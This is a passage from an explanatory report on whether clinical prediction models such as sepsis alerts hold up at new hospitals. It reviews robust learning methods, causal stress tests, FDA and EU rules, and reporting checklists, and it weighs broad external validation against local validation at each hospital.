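Anchor regression gives up some accuracy at hospitals similar to the training hospitals in exchange for protection at less similar ones. It also helps analysts decide how large a shift to prepare for, because γ scales up the differences seen in training. In the example, γ = 10 gives the best weight for a laboratory that is 1.58 units off, about three times the difference in the training data.

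Londschien and colleagues found that the method improved performance in new databases, especially those least similar to the training data. This agrees with the theory, since robust methods should help most when shifts are large. For most of their analyses, the researchers kept three unusual databases out of training: a group of Chicago hospitals with sparser records, a Chinese children's hospital, and a Chinese hospital's patients with suspected infections. Few hospitals would use a model trained on adults to treat children, so the gains may matter less for a typical buyer. The mathematical guarantees cover linear models but not the tree-based version that the researchers developed.

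They also compared outside data with local data. A hospital with very few local patients does best using the outside model unchanged. With more patients, it does best refitting that model, and with enough, training its own model on local data alone. Earlier work by the same group found that quadrupling the outside data helped about as much as doubling the local data. These results don't depend on any causal assumption, and they fit the evidence from the Epic sepsis models that local fitting makes a large difference.

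*Learning Clinical Representations Under Systematic Distribution Shift* (Zhang and Li, 2026) makes a larger claim, though its test was smaller. Zhang and Li trained a neural network on records from three hospital systems to predict death, readmission and deterioration. A second network was trained to identify the hospital from the first network's internal summary of each patient, and the first was trained to prevent this. The first network was also penalized if the best way to predict outcomes from its summaries differed between hospitals.

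At a fourth hospital, the AUROC was 0.842, compared with 0.819 for ordinary training, and the average calibration error was 29% lower (0.039 compared with 0.055). At the training hospitals, the AUROC was almost unchanged. Removing either penalty reduced the AUROC at the fourth hospital to between 0.831 and 0.834.

This is weak evidence. Zhang and Li tested on only one held-out hospital and gave no confidence intervals, and their description of the experiment doesn't name the hospitals or give the number of patients. They report a single AUROC for each method, although there were three outcomes, and they didn't compare their method with others designed for new hospitals. Results from a single test site can easily be misleading. For example, one of the penalties that Rockenschaub and colleagues tried improved performance on Swiss patients but worsened it in an American database.

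The method also assumes that hospital practice affects the records but not the outcome. That is doubtful for readmission, which depends partly on when a hospital discharges its patients. And if one hospital has sicker patients, a network that removes every sign of which hospital a record came from may also remove information about how sick the patient is.

### How reliable are experts' causal graphs?

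Both the choice of causal inputs and the stress test depend on experts' causal judgements. Nastl and Hardt warn that future research may overturn some of their labels. Their conclusions held when they changed any single label, but a stress test may be more sensitive to a single change, since adding one arrow to a causal graph can change which variables an analyst should hold fixed.

Experts can reasonably disagree even about familiar variables. In their sepsis task, Nastl and Hardt classed heart rate and temperature as arguably causal, whereas the graph for the sepsis model shows vital signs as effects of sepsis. Their task was to predict sepsis up to six hours before its recorded onset, so an abnormal reading could be a warning that sepsis is coming or an effect of sepsis that nobody has yet recognised. A graph is easier to judge if it shows when each measurement was taken.

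Algorithms that try to infer causes from data are not a dependable check. Nastl and Hardt ran three. The first identified possible causes in 4 of 14 tasks, the second in 1 of 14, and the third in 1 of 6. The first listed the number of weeks a person had worked in the past year as a cause of unemployment. Nastl and Hardt had classed it as an effect, which is much more plausible.

Data can still expose some mistakes in a graph. The sepsis graph has no arrow from sepsis directly to the lactate order, so among patients of the same age with the same vital signs, clinicians should order the test equally often for those with and without sepsis. If they order it more often for patients with sepsis, they are probably reacting to something that the graph leaves out. An analyst can check this with data from one hospital, but can't use that data to check the arrows from "hospital", which determine what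 a stress test varies.

If clinicians disagree about the graph, an analyst can ask each one to draw it independently, and can then run the stress test on every version. If the worst-case error is similar across versions, the disagreement doesn't matter much for that model. If the error differs a lot, the analyst can ask other hospitals about the disputed arrows.

### What this means for choosing tests

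The evidence against using only causal inputs makes stress tests more useful in one respect. If models with every available feature are usually the most accurate, developers will keep building them, and many of these models will rely on test orders and other local habits. Stress tests can estimate how much harm a change in those habits would do.

A stress test can also help decide whether to keep a fragile input. In the earlier test-ordering example, the model's worst-case error was 8.6% if the log-odds of testing could move by up to 1, and 13.3% if they could move by up to 2. Suppose a second model ignores test orders and has an error of 9% everywhere. The first model is better if hospitals' testing habits stay within the smaller bound, but the second has a lower worst-case error under the larger one. Classifying test orders as causal or non-causal wouldn't show which model to choose.

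The two clinical examples that Nastl and Hardt consider most promising for causal methods also support this use. One is the pneumonia model that rated patients with asthma as low-risk. Asthma may well be a cause of death from pneumonia, so limiting the model to causal features would not have removed it. A clinician who knew that these patients went straight to intensive care could have asked what would happen if they didn't. However, every patient in the data had received hospital treatment, so a stress test on those records couldn't have shown how patients with asthma would do at home.

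The other example is the change of record software that made a model of intensive care deaths less accurate. Performance held up when researchers grouped the different recorded versions of each measurement into a single clinical concept. To do this, they needed to know how the hospital produced its data, but not what causes death.

The findings of Machlanski and colleagues are more troubling for stress tests. If relations that experts consider causal often change between populations, experts may also be wrong about which relations a stress test can safely hold fixed, such as how lactate responds to disease.

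## What do regulators, journals and hospitals ask for, and is it the right test?

Regulators in the United States and Europe want developers to test clinical models on patients like those the models will serve. But none of the main binding rules sets a minimum number of hospitals or limits how much performance may vary between them. Journals mostly ask researchers to report clearly what they did. So each hospital usually has to find out for itself whether a model works there.

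### Devices that the FDA reviews

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews AI software that counts as a medical device. Its most specific advice on multi-site testing is in *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), a draft labeled "Not for implementation" that contains only non-binding recommendations. FDA had put the final version on its lower-priority list for fiscal 2026. Taylor (2026) reports in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that on 1 October 2026 the agency moved it to the top-priority list for fiscal 2027.

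In the draft, FDA advises manufacturers to take test data from sites that supplied no development data, and to explain why the test is a robust external validation. It says a single site is generally not enough to show that the data represent the intended patients. It prefers a mix of settings, such as a large academic hospital and a community hospital, and suggests that three or more geographically diverse US sites or health systems may be appropriate. It also advises manufacturers who rely on foreign data to explain how those patients and their care compare with patients and care in the US.

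The product label should name the study sites and explain how performance differs between important subgroups, which generally include geographic sites and types of equipment. Every estimate should have a confidence interval. If manufacturers followed this advice, a buyer could look up the result from the hospital most like its own.

Three sites are enough to expose a model that fails at almost every hospital, but are much less likely to expose one that fails at only some. If a model does badly at one hospital in five, a random sample of three hospitals will miss the problem 51% of the time, and a sample of ten will miss it 11% of the time. Manufacturers also don't choose sites at random, because they need ones that can supply good data.

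Three sites are also too few to estimate the spread with any useful precision. In the earlier example, with an average AUROC of 0.80 and a τ of 0.04, six hospitals gave a prediction interval of 0.68 to 0.92. With three hospitals, the t distribution has only one degree of freedom, so its multiplier rises from 2.8 to 12.7 and the interval becomes 0.80 ± 0.60, which includes every plausible AUROC.

The draft also includes a small stress test for imaging software that rejects poor-quality images before analysing them. This can raise the software's measured accuracy if the rejected images are the difficult ones, so FDA suggests calculating performance as if the model had got every rejected case wrong. Like the worst-case methods, this replaces an unknown with the least favourable value, but it addresses missing cases at the test sites rather than a change in practice at the next hospital.

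### Updates and monitoring after approval

A manufacturer that wants to refit its model for each hospital needs permission to change an approved device. It can get this in advance through a predetermined change control plan, which describes the changes and how the manufacturer will test them. According to the law firm Ballard Spahr, once the FDA has accepted the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application for each one. The plan may cover changes to every copy of the software or different changes at different sites. The FDA first issued its guidance on these plans in December 2024 and published the final version on 18 August 2025, according to the National Law Review.

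These plans make local fitting easier, and the results for the second Epic sepsis model suggest that this could help many hospitals. But they also make the evidence the FDA saw less informative about the model a hospital runs. If a model is tested at three sites, each with its own fitted version, the results apply only to those versions, and the best evidence available to a fourth hospital is that the fitting procedure worked at the other three.

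The FDA has less settled views on what should happen after installation. In *Request For Public Comment* (2025), it noted that many AI devices are evaluated mainly through retrospective tests or fixed benchmarks, which can't predict how the devices will behave as patients and practice change. It asked companies and hospitals which measures they track, where their data come from, and what drop in performance makes them act. Comments closed on 1 December 2025. The agency stressed that the request was neither guidance nor a proposal to change policy, so it created no duty to monitor devices.

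An August 2026 discussion paper on devices that use generative AI has the same status. The National Law Review's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) describes the paper's proposed "competency assessment", which is loosely modelled on doctors' training. Developers would first test a device on benchmarks and then confirm the results in clinical use. How much this shows about performance across hospitals will depend on where developers confirm the results.

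### Models that the FDA doesn't review

Many prediction models never go through FDA review. American law does not count decision-support software as a medical device if it meets four criteria. For example, the software must support a clinician's decision instead of giving a directive, and the clinician must be able to understand the basis for its advice.

In January 2026 the FDA loosened its reading of these criteria. Mondaq's *"Deregulation" On The Menu* (2026) explains that the agency stopped considering how automated the software is and whether the clinician has to decide quickly, either of which could previously have counted against a product. The change could matter for models that support urgent decisions, such as sepsis alerts, although they would still have to meet all four criteria. The FDA also clarified that vital signs taken at separate moments usually aren't the kind of signal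 that makes software a device. The next day it withdrew its 2017 guidance on the clinical evaluation of medical software.

Mondaq's *FDA "Cuts Red Tape" On Clinical Decision Support Software And Wearable Products* (2026) concludes that companies can probably sell more AI decision support without FDA review. It adds that the FDA's commissioner had promised a new framework for AI, with less regulation before sale and more reliance on monitoring afterwards. Hospitals would then have to find more of the failures themselves, unless manufacturers had to do the monitoring.

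Separate rules cover the software that holds patient records. Most American hospitals use record systems certified under a federal health department programme. Since January 2025, a rule known as HTI-1 has required companies with certified systems to give users information about the predictive models they supply. The 31 items of information include whether anyone tested the model on data from another source, who did so, in what setting, and how well it performed.

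This is the most direct question about external validation in any of the American rules, but a company with no external results can comply by having its software show that the information is unavailable. Even that helps a buyer, who would otherwise have to guess. In December 2025 the department proposed removing these "model card" requirements as part of a wider cut in certification rules.

### The European Union

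Under the EU's Medical Device Regulation, most software that informs diagnosis or treatment needs approval from an independent organisation called a notified body. The manufacturer must supply clinical evidence suited to the device's purpose and keep updating it after sale. The regulation doesn't specify how many hospitals the evidence should come from, so a notified body could reject a single-site study as inadequate only by using its own judgement.

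The EU's AI Act addresses dataset shift more directly. For high-risk systems, which include many medical devices, developers must use training and test data that represent the intended patients. The data must also reflect the geographical and functional setting where the system will be used, as far as its purpose requires. A developer who sells a model to small general hospitals would struggle to justify testing it only at university hospitals. Developers must also declare how accurate the system is and monitor it after sale.

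Most of these duties don't apply to medical devices yet. They were due to apply in August 2027, but the Digital Omnibus, an amending law in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the high-risk duties to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU laws already regulate, such as medical devices. For systems in listed areas of use, the new date is 2 December 2027. It is still unclear how strictly "functional setting" will be interpreted.

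### What journals and reviewers check

TRIPOD+AI, a 27-item checklist from 2024, lists what researchers should report when they publish a prediction model. They should give the number and location of the centres, explain how well the data represent the patients the model is intended for, and identify differences between the development and test data. If they examined how performance varied between hospitals, they should report the results. A related checklist, TRIPOD-Cluster, covers data from several hospitals in more detail.

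The TRIPOD+AI checklist covers the quality of a paper's reporting. A paper can satisfy every item even if the developers tested their model only at their own hospital, as long as it describes that test fully. This is a reasonable limit for a reporting guideline, but readers can't tell from the phrase "followed TRIPOD+AI" whether the model works elsewhere.

PROBAST+AI, published in 2025, is for reviewers judging studies after publication. They assess the participants, predictors, outcome and analysis. They consider separately whether the model was developed soundly, whether the test is likely to be biased, and whether the study applies to the patients they care about. A well-run test at a single hospital can therefore be rated as having a low risk of bias. Reviewers consider whether the results apply to other hospitals under applicability, where the answer depends on the setting they have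 in mind.

Some journals go further and refuse to publish a new model without an external validation. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster et al.) questions this rule because it may encourage researchers to report one favourable result and leave out others. A team with datasets from three outside hospitals could satisfy the journal by reporting only the best result. If the model's AUROC varied between hospitals with a standard deviation of 0.04, the best of three results would on average be about 0.03 above the model's mean across hospitals, even with unlimited patients at each.

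### What developers and hospitals actually do

Published models rarely come with external validation. Brak, Kaymakcioglu and colleagues (2026), in *A systematic review of machine learning approaches for MRI-based brain tumor analysis*, examined 213 studies published between January 2018 and March 2026. Only 40 (18.8%) included external validation. None reported how much performance fell with noisier images, lower resolution or a change of setting. The external validation rate was similar in Wynants and colleagues' older review of cardiovascular models, at 10 of 50 studies.

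The review also shows how hard it is to apply one standard to a whole field. Many of the 213 studies weren't prediction studies as PROBAST defines them, because their models outlined tumours or generated images. Brak and colleagues used PROBAST+AI only for the 15 studies in their meta-analysis, and applied their own simpler eight-item checklist to all 213. That checklist records whether a study had an external validation, but not how many hospitals took part or how different they were. The 40 studies could therefore include some very weak tests.

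Devices on the American market have more evidence, but it doesn't always come from several hospitals. In *How medical AI devices are evaluated*, Wu and colleagues (2021) read the FDA's public summaries for 130 AI devices. For 93 of them, the summary reported no multi-site test. Only 41 summaries gave the number of sites, and 12 of those 41 devices were tested at just one or two. For 126 of the 130 devices, the tests were retrospective, meaning they used existing records or images.

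*Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* (Windecker et al., 2025) is a later and much larger count. It covers 903 devices on the FDA's list of AI-enabled devices, of which 505 had a reported clinical performance study. Only 41 of those studies were prospective. Both counts rely on public summaries, which may omit tests that the FDA saw, so they are better evidence of what a buyer can learn about a device's testing than of which tests the manufacturer ran.

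Hospitals do some of the checking themselves. *Current Use and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Predictive Models in US Hospitals* (Nong et al., 2025), a national survey, found that 65% of hospitals used predictive models, mostly from the company that supplied their record software. Of the hospitals with models, 61% had checked accuracy on their own patients and 44% had checked for bias. Hospitals with more money were more likely to run these checks. The survey didn't establish how good the checks were, and a hospital that looked at only 30 patients could presumably answer yes.

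### The case for broad external validation

The usual argument for external validation is that a model must be shown to work on patients its developers have never seen, preferably by people with no stake in the result. Such testing catches errors that developers easily miss, such as an information leak or a definition of the outcome that makes the model look better than it is. Michigan's evaluation of the first Epic sepsis model was a test of this kind, on a product that hundreds of hospitals were already using. If a model passes such tests in many different places, a new hospital has good reason to expect it to pass there too.

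Van Calster and colleagues accept the need for these tests but reject the idea that passing them makes a model "validated", because patients and measurements vary between places and over time. Researchers often declare success because the AUROC exceeds 0.7 or 0.8, or because the new confidence interval includes the old AUROC. Van Calster and colleagues see no scientific basis for either rule. The second is especially odd because small studies have wide intervals and so are more likely to pass.

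One of their examples is a model of death among hospital patients with COVID-19, which other researchers tested on 24 groups of patients in 16 countries:

| Measure | Ideal | Pooled result | 95% prediction interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| c-statistic | 1 | 0.77 | 0.63–0.87 |
| Observed to expected deaths | 1 | 0.65 | 0.23–1.89 |
| Calibration slope | 1 | 0.50 | 0.34–0.66 |

At a new hospital, the model could plausibly predict anywhere from just over half to more than four times the number of deaths that occur. A journal that required "an external validation" would have accepted any one of the 24 results.

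A test can mislead even when it uses new patients. A neural network for detecting hip fractures in X-rays had an AUROC of 0.78. When researchers matched patients with and without fractures by age, sex, weight, pain and recent falls, the AUROC dropped to 0.67. When they also matched them by type of scanner and urgency of the order, it dropped to 0.52, close to random guessing. The network had apparently learned which patients the staff were worried about, much like a sepsis model that relies on lactate orders. A test at another hospital would reveal this only if that hospital used its scanners differently.

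The strongest evidence for continued testing comes from EuroSCORE, a formula that predicts the risk of death after heart surgery. Researchers tracked its performance over 317,292 operations in Britain and Ireland between 2001 and 2011. At the start, the average predicted risk was 5.6% and 4.1% of patients died. By the end, the predicted risk had risen to 7.6% while the death rate had fallen to 2.8%, so the predictions had gone from about 1.4 times the actual death rate to about 2.7 times. The formula's AUROC stayed between 0.79 and 0.85 with no clear decline. A hospital that checked the formula only once, or kept checking only its AUROC, would have missed the growing error.

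Van Calster and colleagues point out that even good results from dozens of varied places wouldn't guarantee success at the next one. They still want studies across many places, because only those can show how much performance varies. They also recommend testing a model locally before a hospital starts using it, then monitoring and updating it.

### The case for testing at every hospital

Youssef, Pencina and colleagues (2023), in *All models are local*, go further. They call external validation insufficient and suggest that it may not even be necessary. In its place they propose "recurring local validation", which borrows from the way software companies look after models in daily use. Each hospital would

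1. test the model on its own past patients;
2. run it in "silent mode", recording its predictions without showing them to clinicians;
3. adjust it with the data from the silent period;
4. repeat the test regularly for as long as the model is in use.

Their main argument is that a model can't be expected to work everywhere if it uses what they call operational inputs, such as test orders, which describe how a hospital delivers care. They also doubt that it should. If a readmission model did equally well in Palo Alto, Durham and Mumbai, they would want to know how that was possible, given how much the patients and the care differ. A developer who insisted on a universal model might have to discard information that is useful locally.

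In *The myth of generalisability in clinical research and machine learning in health care* (2020), Futoma and colleagues question whether generalisability should be the goal, because a system that helps patients at one hospital is worth having even if it would fail at every other. On this view, a drop in AUROC at other hospitals doesn't count against a model that nobody intends to use there.

That is right for a model that a hospital builds for itself, but Epic sold one formula to hundreds of hospitals. *A roadmap to fair and trustworthy prediction model validation in healthcare* (Ning, Volovici and colleagues, 2023) recommends that researchers first define the target population, then test the model on new patients from it. A hospital's own model should therefore be tested on later patients at that hospital, while a product sold across the country should be tested at many hospitals, because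 its target population is patients nationwide.

Ning and colleagues are sceptical about tests outside the target population because nobody can say what the results should be. Their example is a German score that predicts whether a patient's heart will start beating again after a cardiac arrest. Hearts restarted in 43.8% of the German cases but only 8.2% of cases in a group of Asian countries, where researchers had to correct the score's baseline. A score built on Asian data later outperformed the German one in Asia. Within Europe, however, a rate closer to the German one did not mean better calibration. Two studies with rates of 44% and 50% found poor calibration in some groups of patients, while one with a rate of 28% found good calibration.

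The example supports local models where data are plentiful. It is a weaker argument against testing elsewhere, because the Asian test showed that the baseline was wrong and that a correction helped, which anyone planning to use the score in Asia needed to know.

Models with operational inputs can work at other hospitals, so the claim that they won't carry over is also too strong. Sepsis Watch performed well in an unconnected health system in Ohio, and S-PATH did well at most of 45 hospitals even though it predicts a decision by clinicians. Operational inputs are a reason to expect worse performance at a new hospital, but only testing can show how much worse.

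### Small hospitals and first-time buyers

Local validation is hard for small hospitals because they have few patients. Suppose a hospital admits 5,000 patients a year and 2% of them develop the outcome. Running the model in silent mode for three months would cover 1,250 patients and 25 cases. Even if the model were perfectly calibrated, the 95% confidence interval for the ratio of observed to expected cases would run from about 0.68 to 1.47. The hospital couldn't distinguish a well-calibrated model from one whose predictions were a third too high. Narrowing the interval to between 0.90 and 1.11 would take more than three years of admissions, and by then clinical practice might have changed.

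Youssef and colleagues reply that small amounts of local data can be valuable. They cite a general model of patient deterioration that researchers adapted to COVID-19 patients using data from the first weeks of the pandemic. This is a fair point about adjusting a model, which may only require correcting its baseline, but it doesn't show that a small hospital can tell whether the adjusted model is good enough.

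Local validation also requires staff to repeat the whole test every year. The hospitals least able to do this may be the ones that differ most from the academic centres where developers build models, so requiring only local validation could leave their patients with the least protection.

A hospital buying a model also needs evidence before running it silently. A silent run requires a contract, a connection to the record system and months of waiting, so a hospital can't do one for each of ten competing products. Youssef and colleagues object to the suggestion that a hospital without data could rely on results from a similar population, because nobody has a validated measure of similarity and two hospitals with similar patients may have very different equipment and ways of working. They recommend a pilot phase instead, but that doesn't help the hospital decide which model to pilot.

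Results from other hospitals and results from the buyer's own patients are more useful together than either is alone. Take the model with an average AUROC of 0.80 over six hospitals and a τ of 0.04. Suppose the small hospital's silent trial gives an AUROC of 0.70. With 25 cases the standard error is about 0.06, so the hospital's own data are compatible with anything from 0.58 to 0.82. If the hospital is comparable to the other six, it can average the two sources, weighting each by its precision:

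$$\frac{0.80/0.044^2 + 0.70/0.06^2}{1/0.044^2 + 1/0.06^2} \approx 0.77$$

The 0.044 combines τ with the uncertainty about the average. The resulting interval is about 0.70 to 0.83, roughly half as wide as the one from local data alone. It is somewhat too narrow because it treats τ as known. After the trial, the estimate for a large hospital would depend almost entirely on its local result, while the estimate for a small one would still depend mostly on outside evidence.

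Unlike the first check, later checks can also be distorted by treatment that the model's predictions prompted. If the treatment prevents the predicted outcome, an accurate model can look wrong. A hospital that automatically refits its model to such data could end up with one that underestimates the risk to similar patients. Regular monitoring is still worthwhile, especially for detecting changes in the inputs.

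### Shared assurance laboratories

*A Nationwide Network of Health AI Assurance Laboratories* (Shah, Halamka and colleagues, 2024) proposes that independent centres with data from many patients evaluate models and publish the results, which could help small hospitals that can't test models themselves. The proposers included Shah and Pencina, who had argued for local validation with Youssef. Saria, one of the researchers behind the 2021 stress test, also took part, as did officials from the FDA and the health department. A laboratory's report could help a hospital choose a model, and a local test could then check that choice.

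The Coalition for Health AI, a group of health systems, universities and technology companies, took on organising the laboratories. Critics, including Republican members of Congress, objected in 2024 that large health systems and technology companies could end up judging the products of smaller competitors. The Trump administration, which took office the following year, didn't take up the plan for a national network. The coalition has since focused more on advising hospitals. In September 2025 it published voluntary guidance with the Joint Commission, which accredits most American hospitals, on how to check AI tools before use and monitor them afterwards.

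Laboratories would have had the same weakness as other multi-site tests if they had drawn their data mainly from large academic systems. A rural hospital would then have gained a more independent result, but not necessarily a more relevant one. Federated evaluation might include more kinds of hospital, because a laboratory could supply the software and expertise while each hospital kept its own records on site.

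### How banks handle the same problem

Bank supervisors have had to decide how much testing is enough for models that predict which borrowers will default. In 2011 the US Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, issued influential guidance. They asked banks to have each model examined by people who hadn't built it and didn't depend on it, to compare its predictions with what later happened, and to test how it behaved under unusual conditions. Britain's Prudential Regulation Authority has applied similar principles since May 2024.

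The American supervisors also covered models that banks bought, the closest equivalent to a sepsis alert from a record-software company. They expected the seller to provide evidence from development and testing, and the bank to check the model against its own customers' results. Neither could substitute for the other. Applied to hospitals, this would require both the seller's evidence and a local check, the two things that the opposing sides of the medical dispute defend.

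A developer who chooses how large a shift to test can keep shrinking it until the model passes. The Federal Reserve avoids this problem in its annual stress tests of large banks by setting a bad scenario, such as a deep recession with high unemployment, that every bank has to use. A health regulator could similarly publish a range of testing rates, based on a survey of real hospitals, and ask every developer of a sepsis model to report the model's worst performance within that range.

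The comparison with banks has limits. A large bank employs specialists to examine its models and sees most of its borrowers' defaults in its own accounts, whereas a small hospital has neither the specialists nor a reliable record of every case of sepsis. Supervisors can also order a bank to hold more capital when its models look doubtful. A hospital has no equivalent reserve, and its patients are the ones harmed when a prediction is wrong.
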